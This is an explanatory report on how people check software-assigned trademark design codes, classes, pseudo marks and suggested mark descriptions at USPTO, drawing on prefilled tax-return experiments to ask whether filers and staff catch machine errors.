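# Human review of AI suggestions and automatic classification in government filing systems

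## What gets classified in a filing, and where people check it

Government offices sort trademark applications, patent applications, customs declarations and benefit claims into classes and codes. Staff use the codes to find a record or send it to the right desk. Software now does some of this sorting and drafts wording for some applicants. Human review here means any check by a person who could catch a mistake in the software's output. The best-documented case is the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which examines both trademarks and patents.

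Suppose a grocer applies to register a logo that shows a supermarket with a red five-pointed star above it, inside two touching rectangles, with the words KWIK PANTRY underneath. A USPTO lawyer, the examining attorney, has to decide whether shoppers are likely to confuse it with someone else's existing mark. Software can now fill in five fields of this application. It drafts a mark description (what the logo shows) and a color claim (which colors are part of it), and it assigns an international class, design search codes and pseudo marks, which are alternative spellings for the search system. USPTO's *Head of the class* attributes all five to one tool, the Trademark Classification Agentic Codification Tool (Class ACT), which the office announced in March 2026.

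### The fields, and what a wrong value does

USPTO's 2008 rule, *Changes in the Requirement for a Description of the Mark in Trademark Applications*, requires applicants to describe any mark that is not in standard characters, meaning plain text with no claim to a font or design. The examining attorney then decides whether to print the description on the registration certificate. A printed description must be accurate and cover every significant element, and the examiner requires an amendment if it falls short. A clumsy description that stays off the certificate can stand as long as it doesn't misdescribe the mark. A bad description therefore usually leads to a round of correspondence with the applicant. If nobody catches it, a false statement ends up in a legal document, although USPTO's position is that a description cannot restrict how the public is likely to perceive the mark.

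The description can also affect the search data. In the same rule, USPTO committed to entering codes and pseudo marks that match the applicant's description wherever the drawing reasonably supports it. One commenter had raised the case of a shape that the applicant calls an inverted V and the office sees as a mountain. Under this practice, an applicant who accepts a machine's suggested description of "mountain" without checking it may also get a mountain code.

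To claim color, an applicant must name the colors, state that they are a feature of the mark, and say separately where each one appears, according to filing guidance on USPTO.report, a third-party site. A black-and-white drawing covers use in any color, and a color claim gives up that breadth. If the grocer plans to print the shop's red star in green next year, a suggested claim to red could describe the drawing accurately and still be a mistake, and a reviewer would not find it by comparing the text with the picture.

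An international class is one of the 45 categories of goods and services in the Nice Classification. Searchers use classes to narrow long lists of results, so a search limited to the correct class can miss a record assigned to the wrong one. The class number has little legal weight. Section 30 of the Trademark Act, reproduced in USPTO's *TMEP Chapter 1400* (part of the examiners' manual), permits a classification for administrative convenience, "but not to limit or extend the applicant's or registrant's rights". Misidentifying the goods and services in the written list, however, can delay or prevent registration, according to USPTO's *Online trademark tools*.

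A design search code is a six-digit number that records one visual element, so that people can find similar logos. The digits run from broad to narrow. USPTO's *Guides, Manuals, and Resources* gives the example of a single five-pointed star, coded 01.01.03, where category 01 covers celestial bodies, natural phenomena and maps, division 01 covers stars and comets, and section 03 covers one star with five points. Coders record only the prominent elements, which takes some judgment. USPTO's *Design search codes* gives the example of an intricate picture of a man and a boy in a supermarket, with a scale, a cash register and food. It treats the supermarket (07.03.06) as prominent but not the cash register.

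USPTO's *Coding of Design Marks in Registrations* (2011) said that examining attorneys relied solely on these codes when they examined marks with designs. If an earlier logo lacks a code, the examiner of a later, similar logo may never see it. USPTO's *Trademarks introduces AI features to make your experience easier* (2026) announced in April that users can now also upload a picture to a beta search tool, which returns marks with similar design elements.

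Pseudo marks do the same for words. A pseudo mark of QUICK PANTRY would let a search for "quick" find the grocer's logo. USPTO's *Transitioning from TESS*, a guide to the current search system, lists a single field that combines the words of a mark with its pseudo marks and translations, so searchers benefit from a pseudo mark even if they don't know it exists. If a pseudo mark is missing, a searcher can use a pattern that allows for several spellings, but they have to think of the odd spelling first.

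The codes on a patent application work more like a mailing address, because they help determine which examiner receives it. They are symbols from the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which USPTO and the European Patent Office agreed in 2010 to adopt jointly. G01S 17/894, for instance, falls in the group for lidar. Some symbols also carry a C* ("C-star") label, which means they cover something the applicant claims as the invention, rather than something the application only mentions. Feild (2021), in *CPC Routing and Application Initiatives*, wrote that USPTO uses classification to group applications by technology, match each to an examiner and set the time for examining it. According to an audit by the Commerce Department OIG (2023), the inspector general for USPTO's parent department, an algorithm does the matching automatically. It compares the symbols with the applications each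 examiner has handled before, among other factors, and uses only symbols with a C*. A wrong label can therefore send a file to an examiner who doesn't know the field.

### Suggestions and assignments

The machine's output enters a filing either as a suggestion, which has no effect until a person adopts it, or as an assignment, which stands unless someone changes it.

The description and color claim are suggestions. *New Trademark Center features* (USPTO, 2026) announced that the optional feature launched in April 2026 in Trademark Center, USPTO's filing website. USPTO's slides for a public briefing in March 2026 told applicants they could edit or delete the text (USPTO, 2026). Classes, design codes, pseudo marks and automatic C* labels are assignments. An office can go further and set a confidence threshold, a score above which it accepts a machine's code without human review.

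Suggestions and assigned codes differ in what happens when nobody checks them. If the grocer ignores a suggested description, the field stays empty until the grocer writes one, but an assigned code becomes part of the searchable record even if everybody ignores it. The distinction is not firm, because an applicant who accepts suggested text without reading it has treated it much like an assigned code.

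### Five places where a person can catch the error

Applicants are the first to check, before they submit the filing. They know their logo and their plans for it better than anyone at the office, so they can judge a description or a color claim. They can't check the design codes at this point. Commenters on the 2008 rule asked for optional fields where applicants could propose codes, but USPTO declined because it thought people unfamiliar with design codes would find the request confusing without seeing the codes for their own mark.

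Agency staff check the classification next. In 2008, a Pre-Examination section entered design codes and pseudo marks by hand before an examining attorney received the file. Class ACT has changed that order. Employees still review the information, but examiners and the public can use it almost instantly, according to a press release (USPTO, 2026). An employee may still correct the supermarket's code, but someone may already have run a search by then.

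Then the file reaches the examiner, who can revise or add to a trademark's codes. The grocer's examiner sees the grocer's codes on screen next to the logo. But whether the search finds a conflict depends on how other people's marks were coded, and the examiner sees those marks only if their codes bring them up. On the patent side, the examiner can challenge a C* label, and a supervisory examiner decides the challenge. USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications* (2022), a chapter of the patent examiners' manual, covers these challenges together with the assignment and transfer of files. The topics are related because changing the label can change who has to do the work.

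An auditor checks a sample of files to estimate how often the process goes wrong, and correcting individual files is a by-product. Automatic C* labels began in December 2020, and USPTO's *Patent Public Advisory Committee quarterly meeting* (2021) slides list a quality check on a limited sample of applications immediately after classification. The inspector general's audit is a check of this kind from outside the office.

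Finally, applicants and members of the public can ask USPTO to correct design codes. USPTO sends applicants a notice of the codes assigned to their mark. In one notice, it listed codes for plain, paired and touching rectangles, explained that the codes had "no legal significance", and promised to process any request to add or delete one within two business days. USPTO's *Invitation to the Public to Submit Suggestions Regarding Database Design Codes* (2004) let anyone suggest corrections, whether or not they owned the mark. USPTO decides at its discretion whether to make a correction and, under the terms of that invitation, does not reply, so the person who suggested it has to check the database for the result.

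### Counting errors and counting catches

Suppose the correct coding of the KWIK PANTRY logo has five codes, all real USPTO codes. The machine assigns four, including one for an eagle that isn't in the logo.

| Design element | Code | In the logo | Machine assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single five-pointed star | 01.01.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Plain single-line rectangles | 26.11.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly two rectangles | 26.11.13 | Yes | Yes |
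| Rectangles touching or intersecting | 26.11.16 | Yes | No |
| Supermarket | 07.03.06 | Yes | No |
| Eagle | An eagle code | No | Yes |

Precision is the share of assigned codes that are correct, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of correct codes that the machine assigned, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Both figures depend on someone deciding which codes are correct, and two careful coders may disagree when applying a rule about "prominent" elements.

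The USPTO slides *Patents artificial intelligence (AI) tools* (Such, 2020) report 76.58% precision and 75.68% recall for automatic C* labels. For "applied" labels, apparently those from the ordinary process of the time, the figures were 76.95% and 79.08%. The automatic labels were therefore about as precise as the applied ones. Their recall was about three points lower, but with 1,141 and 1,228 symbols reviewed, that gap could be chance. Their specificity, the share of symbols that should go without a label and did, was higher, at 33.33% against 23.71%. None of these figures is high for either set of labels.

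Precision and recall measure how well the machine classifies, while the detection rate measures the share of errors in the checked records that the reviewer finds. The KWIK PANTRY record has three errors: one wrong code, for an eagle, and two missing codes. A reviewer who only deletes the eagle code has a detection rate of one in three. The deletion raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 60%.

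An office can't work out the detection rate from its log of corrections. If reviewers change 2% of codes, they may have found every error, or 10% of the codes may have been wrong and they found only a fifth of them. To tell which, somebody has to establish the true number of errors in some other way.

In independent review, a person codes the record before seeing the machine's result, then compares the two. In dependent review, the person checks the record with the machine's answer in view. Dependent review is quicker. Independent review gives up most of the time the machine saved, which is a reason to use it only for samples. The risk in dependent review is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have studied this tendency in experiments. Accepting a wrong output is a commission error, as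 when the reviewer leaves the eagle in place. Missing something because the machine did not flag it is an omission error, as when the reviewer never thinks of the supermarket.

The missing supermarket code is harder to notice than the spurious eagle code. A reviewer can check whether the drawing contains an eagle at a glance, but to find a missing code, they have to list the drawing's prominent elements and look each one up in the code manual, which means repeating the whole coding task.

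The same thing happens later, in searches. The eagle code puts a supermarket logo among the eagles, where the next person who searches for eagles sees it and can write in to report the mistake. The missing code keeps the logo out of every search for 07.03.06, and nobody who runs that search has reason to suspect that a logo is missing. A search for five-pointed stars would still find it, if the searcher thinks to try stars and is willing to page through the results. The image search may find it too. Otherwise the examiner approves a similar supermarket logo without knowing that the search missed one.

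Errors are easier to catch in patent routing. The examiner who should have received a misdirected application doesn't know it exists, but the one who does receive it can see that it's in the wrong field and has a motive to complain.

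## Suggested wording that the applicant checks

The KWIK PANTRY grocer files through Trademark Center, which is now the only way to apply for a US trademark registration, according to the USPTO's *Trademark Center updates and training*. *Innovation at the USPTO!* (2026), Mixon's post on a blog of the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, describes how to use Trademark Center's description and color claim generator. The applicant uploads an image of the logo, and the system proposes a description and a color claim. The applicant reads both closely for accuracy, accepts, rejects or changes them, and imports the wording they keep into the application.

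For the grocer's logo, the proposed text might run: "The mark consists of a supermarket beneath a red five-pointed star, inside two touching rectangles, with the words KWIK PANTRY below." A claim to the color red would come with it. (The wording is invented.)

### Why USPTO offers it

Before 2008, an applicant could leave out the description unless the examining attorney asked for one. When the USPTO began requiring one, it expected design coding to become more accurate and efficient and pseudo marks to improve. Everyone who files a logo now has to write a short text in a house style that most people have never seen.

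In a March 2026 briefing, USPTO told applicants that it issues many requirements to amend mark descriptions, and that its description generator would give customers with little filing experience an example of the formatting USPTO wants. In the launch notice, USPTO promised that the suggestions would remove the guesswork and "reduce processing delays".

These reasons concern format and correspondence more than accuracy. A description can follow the house style and still omit an element, such as a rectangle. The applicants who most need the example are also the least likely to know which elements the USPTO considers significant.

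### What the applicant signs

Before a trademark application is submitted, someone must sign it and declare that its facts are accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief. A willful false statement can bring a fine or imprisonment. Under 37 CFR 11.18, USPTO's rule on signatures and certifications, anyone who presents a paper to the office also certifies that its factual claims have support, as far as they know after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. The rule applies to applicants who file for themselves as well as to lawyers, and it has no exception for wording that came from software, including USPTO's own.

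USPTO published guidance on AI tools in the Federal Register (2024), two years before it began suggesting descriptions to filers. It wrote that such tools could lower the cost of practicing before the office and mentioned a 2023 panel at which patent practitioners acknowledged that a person has to verify the output. The guidance also applies the duty of reasonable inquiry to filings that people prepare with AI, and they cannot meet that duty by trusting the tool to be accurate.

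For a logo description, a reasonable inquiry is presumably short. The applicant holds the text next to the picture and goes through both.

### What the drawing settles and what the words can still change

A registration on the Principal Register, the main US trademark register, carries a legal presumption that the registrant owns the mark and has the exclusive right to use it for the listed goods or services. USPTO's *TMEP / Application Requirements*, another chapter of the trademark examiners' manual, lists this presumption among the advantages of registering there. The drawing, which is the image the applicant submitted, determines what the mark is. The description puts the drawing into words and can't add elements to the mark or remove them.

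Most errors in the description can be fixed because the drawing shows what the mark looks like. Suppose a grocer's drawing has a star above a supermarket, but the suggested text says it's an eagle and the grocer signs without noticing. The examining attorney can compare the text with the drawing and send an office action (a letter that the applicant must answer to keep the application alive) requiring a description that fits the drawing. The grocer loses some time but keeps the filing date. Under 37 CFR 2.72, an applicant may amend a description or a drawing before registration as long as the change doesn't materially alter the mark. The grocer can therefore change "eagle" to "star" in the text, since the drawing already showed a star. Changing the drawing to show an eagle would probably materially alter the mark.

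After USPTO registers a mark, the owner can still request a correction or amendment under Section 7 of the Trademark Act. The form, *PTO-1597 Section 7 Request*, works only for active registrations. It is in TEAS, the older filing system, and USPTO lists it among the forms that will soon leave TEAS as the agency moves everything to Trademark Center by spring 2027. The limit on altering the mark also applies to these requests.

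A color claim is harder to undo because it has to match the drawing. According to the guidance on USPTO.report, an applicant who claims colors must submit a matching color drawing, and USPTO requires a color claim from anyone who files a color drawing. If the grocer uploads the red version of the logo, a suggested claim to red correctly describes that image. Deleting the claim would leave a color drawing with no claim, so a grocer who wants to keep the star's color open needs to upload a black-and-white drawing instead. The grocer therefore makes the important choice, which drawing to upload, before the generator produces any text.

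The grocer's color claim may also be incomplete if it mentions only red and the rectangles have black outlines, because the same manual has separate instructions for color drawings that contain black, white or gray.

### Are filers good checkers?

USPTO's announcements give no figures for how many applicants accept, edit or delete the suggestions, or how many suggestions are wrong. USPTO's July 2026 bulletin says that Class ACT had analyzed 250,000 applications, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

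The closest evidence comes from prefilled tax returns. Finland, Sweden and Denmark introduced them in the 1990s, as Müller recounts in *Experimental Studies on Tax Compliance Behavior* (2019), and many countries have followed. As in the USPTO's arrangement, a public authority supplies the content and the person who files it remains legally responsible for any mistake.

Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (2017), ran an online experiment with 554 working adults in the UK. Each played a fictitious taxpayer with two sources of self-employment income, 25,200 and 27,100 units of experimental money, plus rent and some expenses. They filled in a return, paid 40% tax on what they declared, and kept the rest, converted at 50 pence per 1,000 units. The chance of an audit never exceeded 10%, and anyone caught underpaying owed the unpaid tax plus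 a penalty of half that amount. Participants could therefore expect to earn more on average by underpaying, and they knew roughly why.

The researchers randomly varied one field, the total for self-employment income. Participants got it blank, correct, too high or too low. The high total counted one income source twice, and the low total left one out. The form listed the amounts behind the total, so an attentive participant could spot the duplicate.

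In the too-high group, 35 participants (40%) declared too much income. Of these, 28 had left the wrong total in place, roughly a third of the whole group. The mistake cost each of the 28 about £5 (40% tax on the duplicated income) in a task where the average participant earned £29.62. They took 139 seconds on average to complete the form, about as long as honest participants whose form was correct from the start, so it looks as though they never checked the total.

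This is the most worrying number for a trademark office because it can't be the result of cheating. Participants accepted the error even though doing so lost them money.

The same experiment also gives a good reason to offer suggestions, though. When the prefilled total was correct, 99% of people filed the right figure in that field, compared with 75% of those who started with a blank. At those rates, a form that was right four times in five would produce fewer wrong entries than a blank form, even if nobody corrected its mistakes. Some of the 25% were cheating rather than confused, so the break-even point for mark descriptions could be quite different. But a generator can reduce the total number of errors without vigilant users if it makes fewer mistakes than the applicants it replaces, and USPTO's complaint about amendments suggests that applicants make many.

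### Why students in Cologne did better

*Less cheating?* (Fochmann, Mueller and Overesch, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment that suggests the opposite. As Müller describes the design, 213 participants, mostly undergraduates, solved number puzzles over six rounds for €0.42 each. They wrote down their earnings after every round, then filed a tax return with six income fields. The tax rate was 25%, and the chance of an audit was 30%. Some returns started blank and some were prefilled correctly. In the others, three of the six prefilled amounts were wrong, either all too low or all too high, by a random amount.

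Participants changed more than 90% of the wrong values, though they could replace a wrong figure with a lie that suited them. They almost always lowered income that was too high. When it was too low, they left small errors alone but raised the figure if the gap was large. Müller repeated the exercise with 158 people and half-prefilled returns, and again found that people's responses depended on the size and direction of the error.

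About a third of the British participants passively overpaid, while hardly any of the Cologne participants left an excessive figure alone. Several differences between the designs could explain this. The Cologne participants had earned the money themselves, had the right number for each field on paper and could also display it on screen, and were instructed to check whether the return was correct. The British participants had to read a stranger's profile and add two amounts together. No experiment has separated these explanations, but the simplest is that people catch errors when the right answer is in front of them in the same form as the wrong one.

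A trademark filer falls somewhere between these cases. The grocer owns the logo and cares about it, as the Cologne students cared about their earnings, but has no correct description to compare with the suggestion. The grocer can't look up whether the second rectangle is a significant element. If the suggestion wrongly lists an eagle, the Cologne result is probably the better guide.

### Locks, warnings and confirmations

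An office could try to make filers check by adding extra steps or warnings. Fonseca and Grimshaw tested three versions on the form that understated income. One group had to tick a box to unlock the field with the wrong figure, then tick again to confirm the new one. A second group saw a permanent message that most people in their circumstances entered more than 40,000, and that lower values were more likely to lead to an audit. A third group saw the same message only if they tried to file a figure below 40,000.

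| Form | Average liability declared (experimental units) |
|---|---|
| Blank | 58,629 |
| Correct total | 61,936 |
| Total too high | 67,711 |
| Total too low | 49,456 |
| Too low, with a locked field | 44,547 |
| Too low, with a permanent message | 52,190 |
| Too low, with a message after a low entry | 55,660 |

Fewer people filed a correct return with the lock than with the plain too-low form, and the honest ones needed 56 seconds more, because the lock hindered the people who wanted to fix the mistake. The permanent message had no detectable effect on honesty but slowed honest participants by over 90 seconds each. The message triggered by a low entry raised the amount people declared by about an eighth but didn't significantly change how many filed correctly.

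A trademark site could copy the responsive message only if its software could detect errors. In the experiment, the researchers knew the true income and used it to trigger the message. If USPTO's system could have detected that the grocer's description lacked a rectangle, it could also have added the rectangle.

Asking people to confirm the text takes less effort. In *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues (2020) had some participants confirm that each amount they reported was accurate. According to van Dijk's summary of the results, confirmation increased correct reporting only when the prefilled return overstated what people owed, so correcting it would save them money.

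This is mildly encouraging for trademarks, where the filer rarely gains from a wrong description. The drawing determines the mark regardless, and a false statement only makes an office action more likely. Most of what tax researchers worry about, such as people keeping the benefit of an authority's mistake, therefore doesn't apply. The remaining problem is inattention, and a confirmation step seems to help a little with that. But the incentive to check is weaker than in the laboratory, because an overpaying taxpayer loses a known sum at once, while the grocer risks a letter some months later.

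There is even less evidence from real filers. California Policy Lab's *2018 Tax Filing Season Honesty and Accuracy Nudge* (2020) reports a trial in which California tax filers received a reminder to be honest and accurate. Errors in reported withholding seemed to fall modestly, but they occurred in under 1% of returns, too few to rule out chance.

### What the suggestion leaves out

Prefilled tax returns that omit something are the better parallel for a suggested description that misses an element. *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance* (Kotakorpi and Laamanen, 2016) studies a period when Finland's tax authority sent prefilled returns to only some taxpayers. Many recipients accepted the return as it came. According to Fonseca and Grimshaw's summary of the findings, recipients were more likely to report the items already on the return and less likely to claim deductions that weren't.

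Someone who forgets a deduction pays more tax, so greed is a poor explanation for leaving it out. The missing deductions may have been ones people had no right to claim, and the researchers had no audits to check this. But a study by Gillitzer and Skov, which Müller cites, found that the number of charitable deductions claimed in Denmark doubled when the tax authority began to prefill them. This suggests that many donors had not been claiming the deduction.

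*The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* (Doxey, Lawson and Stinson, 2021) reports similar results from two online experiments on income that leaves no paper trail, such as cash tips. Compared with returns people completed themselves, prefilled returns led to less honest reporting when they lacked an estimate of this income and more honest reporting when they included one. People did profit from the omission in these experiments, so the results combine the effects of temptation and inattention.

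The grocer has no such temptation, but may well also treat the prefilled text as the list of things to check. The grocer might read "a supermarket", "a star" and "a rectangle", find each of them in the logo, and approve the sentence without noticing that there are two rectangles. If the tax results carry over, applicants will delete most of the wrongly suggested items, such as an eagle that isn't in the logo, but will fail to add many of the missing ones. A simple countermeasure would be to have applicants list the parts of the logo before they see the suggestion, though this would be less convenient for them.

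USPTO could use its own correspondence to compare how often examining attorneys require amendments to suggested descriptions that applicants accepted, suggested descriptions they edited, and descriptions they wrote themselves. Applicants who write their own descriptions may be more experienced or have more unusual logos, which could also affect how often amendments are required. And as with any log of corrections, a lower count wouldn't necessarily mean better descriptions, because examining attorneys might be less likely to look for omissions when the sentences are fluent and correctly formatted.

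## Trademark codes and classes that become searchable before staff review

When the grocer submits the KWIK PANTRY application, Class ACT assigns codes to the logo, and anyone can search by those codes almost immediately. Before March 2026, USPTO employees assigned the codes, which could take about five months to appear. The software makes new applications much easier to find, but people can now rely on a code before any employee has looked at it.

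### How staff coded logos

An employee looked up a code for each significant element of the drawing and added a pseudo mark for any unusual spelling. Logos that replace a word with a picture, such as a heart for "love", also need a pseudo mark. *How AI Is Changing Trademark Examination at the USPTO* (2026), an article by GleanMark, which sells trademark searches, also lists classification among the manual steps.

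USPTO's *Request for Comments on Removal of Paper Search Collection of Marks* (2006) describes a strict check of trademark codes. The office gave employees and contractors a proficiency exam and used the results to choose quality reviewers, who looked at every design code and pseudo mark before it went into the search system. Monthly refresher training covered the problems the reviewers found.

USPTO had reason to be strict. In 2002 it told Congress that it planned to remove part of its paper search files, and members of the public objected that the electronic records had too many design coding errors. USPTO kept the paper files for logos while it worked on the problem. Manual coding is therefore not an error-free standard for judging Class ACT. In 2011 USPTO still promised internal quality review of design codes but didn't specify whether reviewers saw all of them.

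The five months were mostly waiting time. USPTO blamed the delay on a surge in applications, and coding one logo presumably took an employee minutes. Demand was certainly high: according to USPTO's *Trademark quality improves as inventory falls below 350,000* (2025), applicants filed more than 824,000 new classes in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 7.4% more than the year before. (USPTO counts classes because one application can cover several.)

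Software removes the wait for coding, but people still review the results. If employees check every record, applications could wait for that check instead.

### What Class ACT does, and when people look at it

The USPTO announced Class ACT on March 19, 2026. The tool assigns an international class only to applications that don't already have one, so its class errors affect only those applications.

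USPTO's slogans differ on whether the results enter the search system within minutes or within seconds. In its July bulletin, the office wrote that the tool had also immediately made records already in the pre-examination queue searchable.

Employees review the information later. USPTO's press release reads as though they review all of it. IPO's *USPTO Adds AI Features to Trademark Search and Application Tools*, a notice from an association of intellectual property owners, describes the output as "still subject to human review", which could also mean that employees check only selected records. Neither document gives a deadline for the review.

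The number of applications gives some idea of how much work a full review would involve. Class ACT had processed over 67,000 filings by April 29, less than six weeks after the announcement, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of a USPTO webinar. That is about 1,600 a day. The total was 250,000 according to the July bulletin. FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*, which covers a September talk, has usage figures for other tools but no newer total for Class ACT.

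If an employee spent one minute on each of those 250,000 applications, the work would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly seven people working full time from the launch to early July. At ten minutes each, it would take about seventy people. The one and ten minutes are guesses, and many applications have no logo, so the real figures could be much lower. A quick look at every record is therefore feasible, but a review thorough enough to find missing codes would use up much of the labor the software was supposed to save.

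### What the office has published about accuracy

In the press release, Kathleen Cooney-Porter, a senior legal advisor at USPTO, described the tool's accuracy as high. The office's public accounts of Class ACT don't give an accuracy figure, identify the reviewers or the underlying AI model, or report how often employees change a code.

A single accuracy figure wouldn't be enough for Class ACT, because assigning classes, design codes and pseudo marks are different tasks. A short list of goods usually has one correct class out of 45. A logo can need half a dozen design codes, and the tool can get some right and miss others. Pseudo marks are harder to score, since nobody can list every spelling that a searcher might try. If Class ACT were excellent at classes and poor at design codes, an average would hide the difference.

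USPTO may already have much of the data. At the April webinar, officials promised logs, version controls and auditability for the office's AI systems, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' writing. If Class ACT keeps such logs, USPTO could count how many codes employees add, delete or replace in each field, though these counts wouldn't reveal the errors that employees miss.

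The office seems to follow usage more closely. Its chief information officer, Deborah Stephens, said in September that USPTO makes sure AI is sound before releasing it, and that staff are "looking at adoption metrics and usage all the time", FedScoop reported. Usage is a reasonable measure for a chatbot, because employees will stop using one that wastes their time, but a poor one for Class ACT, which would have analyzed just as many applications if half its codes had been wrong.

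Officials said they wouldn't expand generative AI for patent examiners without clear evidence of quality gains, according to Snell & Wilmer. The trademark side moved faster. Greg Dodson, the deputy commissioner for trademark administration, said it had done "basically nothing in the AI space" as of the fall before the launches. It may still have tested Class ACT thoroughly before the launch, but it was also looking for vendors to help with examination and quality review, which suggests that it hasn't settled on how to check quality.

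Outsiders could normally ask about this at meetings of USPTO's public advisory committees. When the office automated C* labels for patents, it described its quality check in slides for the patent committee. But in early 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick fired all 18 voting members of the patent and trademark committees. Robertson (2026) reports in *USPTO advisory committee lapse erodes accountability, former members say* that, as of September 2026, the committees hadn't met for nearly two years. Class ACT therefore launched without a public committee meeting where someone could have asked for its error rate.

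USPTO reported that 96.3% of first actions and 98.5% of final decisions on trademarks met its quality standards in fiscal 2025, against goals of 95.5% and 97.0%. These figures measure examining attorneys' decisions, such as whether they were right to refuse a mark, and don't cover the codes. The fiscal year also ended almost six months before Class ACT was released.

Even next year's figures may show little about the codes. An examining attorney who searches for supermarkets, finds no conflict and approves the mark has made a sound decision on the evidence. If a reviewer grades that decision by repeating the search with the same codes, the reviewer will also miss any conflicting logo that was absent from the first results.

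Researchers could test Class ACT's design codes against those that other countries' trademark offices assign to the same logo, since a company that files in several countries may get a separate set of codes from each office. USPTO's design codes derive from the Vienna Classification, an international system for the pictures in trademarks that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers. Researchers would have to convert between versions of the system and allow for disagreements about which elements are prominent.

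### Early codes compared with no codes

Whether the new order does harm depends on what a searcher would have found under the old one. Suppose the grocer files on April 1. A delivery company whose planned logo also shows a supermarket searches for supermarkets on April 10 and files on April 15. USPTO's first response took 5.6 months on average in fiscal 2025, so an examining attorney reaches the company's application in early October. An earlier application can block a later one even while both are pending, so the company's search and the attorney's search both need to find the grocer's logo.

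| How the grocer's logo gets a supermarket code | Company's search in April | Examiner's search in October |
|---|---|---|
| Staff code the logo by hand in September | Misses the logo | Finds it |
| Class ACT assigns the code on April 1 | Finds it | Finds it |
| Class ACT omits the code and staff add it in May | Misses it | Finds it |
| Class ACT omits the code and nobody adds it | Misses it | Misses it |

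(The dates are invented, and the first row assumes that the employee would have coded the logo correctly.)

The company is better off with Class ACT if the tool gets the code right. If the tool omits the code and staff add it in May, the company is no worse off than under manual coding, which would have left the grocer's logo without any codes in April. The examining attorney still finds the conflict in October. Only the outcome in the last row is worse for the company than manual coding.

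Releasing codes before review does little harm if the review happens within a few months and reviewers find the omissions. But they may not find them. An employee who opens the grocer's record sees correct codes for a star and two rectangles, and may well move on without noticing that others are missing.

Early codes have a drawback that the table leaves out. Previously, a searcher who knew about the backlog knew that logos from the last five months had no codes, and could plan to search again later. The grocer's record now has several codes and looks finished. If the delivery company assumes that recent filings are fully coded, it has less reason to repeat its search before paying for signs.

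### When nobody adds the missing code

Searchers can also find the grocer's logo by the words KWIK PANTRY, especially if the delivery company wants a similar name. The design codes matter more for a logo without words. Suppose the grocer also applies to register the picture on its own, and the record again lacks code 07.03.06.

The delivery company's search for supermarkets doesn't return the picture, and a search for five-pointed stars may return too many logos to look through. USPTO suggests narrowing such a broad search with a second design element or coordinated classes, which are groups of classes for related goods and services.

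Each code added to a search makes it more likely to miss relevant logos. If the company searches for logos with both a star and a supermarket, the grocer's logo will appear only if its record has both codes. Suppose Class ACT assigned each correct code 90% of the time and its omissions were independent. A search for one code would find 90% of the relevant logos, a search for two would find 81%, and a search for three about 73%. Limiting the search by class also requires the class to be right, though including coordinated classes can recover some records that the tool put in a neighboring class.

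The company finds no conflict, so it paints the logo on its vans and applies to register it. Months later, the examining attorney runs a similar search and also finds no conflict. The USPTO then publishes the logo, and anyone who believes the registration would harm them has 30 days to oppose it or ask for more time.

The grocer can oppose the logo only if he or she notices the application in time. Large companies pay for services that watch for new filings, but the owner of one shop probably doesn't. If nobody objects, USPTO registers the logo, and the grocer may first learn of it by seeing it on a van. The grocer can still petition to cancel the registration, though a claim that the two logos are likely to confuse shoppers generally has to come within five years. The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside USPTO, decides both oppositions and cancellations.

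The company may lose its logo even though it searched properly, and the grocer has to pay for a dispute that one more code might have prevented. The two sides will argue about whether the logos look alike and who used theirs first, and neither has any reason to bring up design codes. USPTO won't learn that a coding error was the cause unless someone there looks into why two searches missed the grocer's picture.

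### Finding the logo without the code

Searchers can also look for words in the description of a mark. If the grocer's description mentions a supermarket, a search for "supermarket" in that field finds the picture even though the code is missing. The search works less well if the description has "grocery store" or "building" instead.

Class ACT may also have drafted the description, so the description and the codes can share an error. If the software mistakes the supermarket for an ordinary building, it could write "a building" in the description and leave out 07.03.06, and both searches would fail. If the grocer changes "building" to "supermarket" before filing, searchers can find the mark through its description even without the code.

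People can search by image without knowing the right word. USPTO had chosen a vendor and begun testing an image search tool in early 2020, but shelved it during the pandemic, according to GleanMark. It announced the current beta version on April 2, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2026). With this version, the delivery company might find the grocer's picture whatever codes the picture's record has.

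But the tool might not find the grocer's picture until the picture is registered. Snell & Wilmer and Mondaq both describe it as a search of federally registered marks. If it leaves out pending applications, it can't serve as a backup for the records that most need one, because staff are least likely to have reviewed the codes on newly filed applications.

It is also unclear how much the tool helps examining attorneys. In its March slides, USPTO presented the new search technology as an improvement to external search, meaning search by the public. USPTO told subscribers that since February 2026 it has also used design search codes for sound marks, and that users can search by type, such as music, human speech or animal sounds. But if a sound mark has the wrong code, users can't find it with an image search instead.

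USPTO has tried a backup for design codes before. In 2006 it planned to code logos under both the Vienna-based system and an older one from its paper files. It reasoned that the same error was unlikely to occur in both, so a search of one would find a logo miscoded in the other. The older system covered registrations from August 2007 to January 2011. USPTO then dropped it because it was less precise, few people searched it, and it cost about $531,000 a year.

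Image search could now play that role with less work for searchers, who don't have to learn a second set of codes. But the 2006 reasoning applies only if image search and the software that assigns codes make different mistakes. Both might fail on a supermarket drawn in a few abstract lines. USPTO could test this by checking how many logos with known coding errors the image search finds.

### Asking for a correction

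A grocer whose mark is missing the supermarket code is in a good position to get it added, because USPTO notifies applicants of the design codes it assigns. It began sending these notices in October 2005 and added similar ones for pseudo marks in April 2006. USPTO called this "an optimal quality check", reasoning that applicants have the strongest interest in making sure other people can find their marks.

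To request a change, the grocer emails USPTO a name, the application's serial number, the codes to add or delete, and a brief justification. If USPTO agrees, the new list appears in its public status database. The grocer can see that the list has an eagle and no supermarket without knowing anything about design codes, but has to look up the supermarket code, 07.03.06, in the manual before writing.

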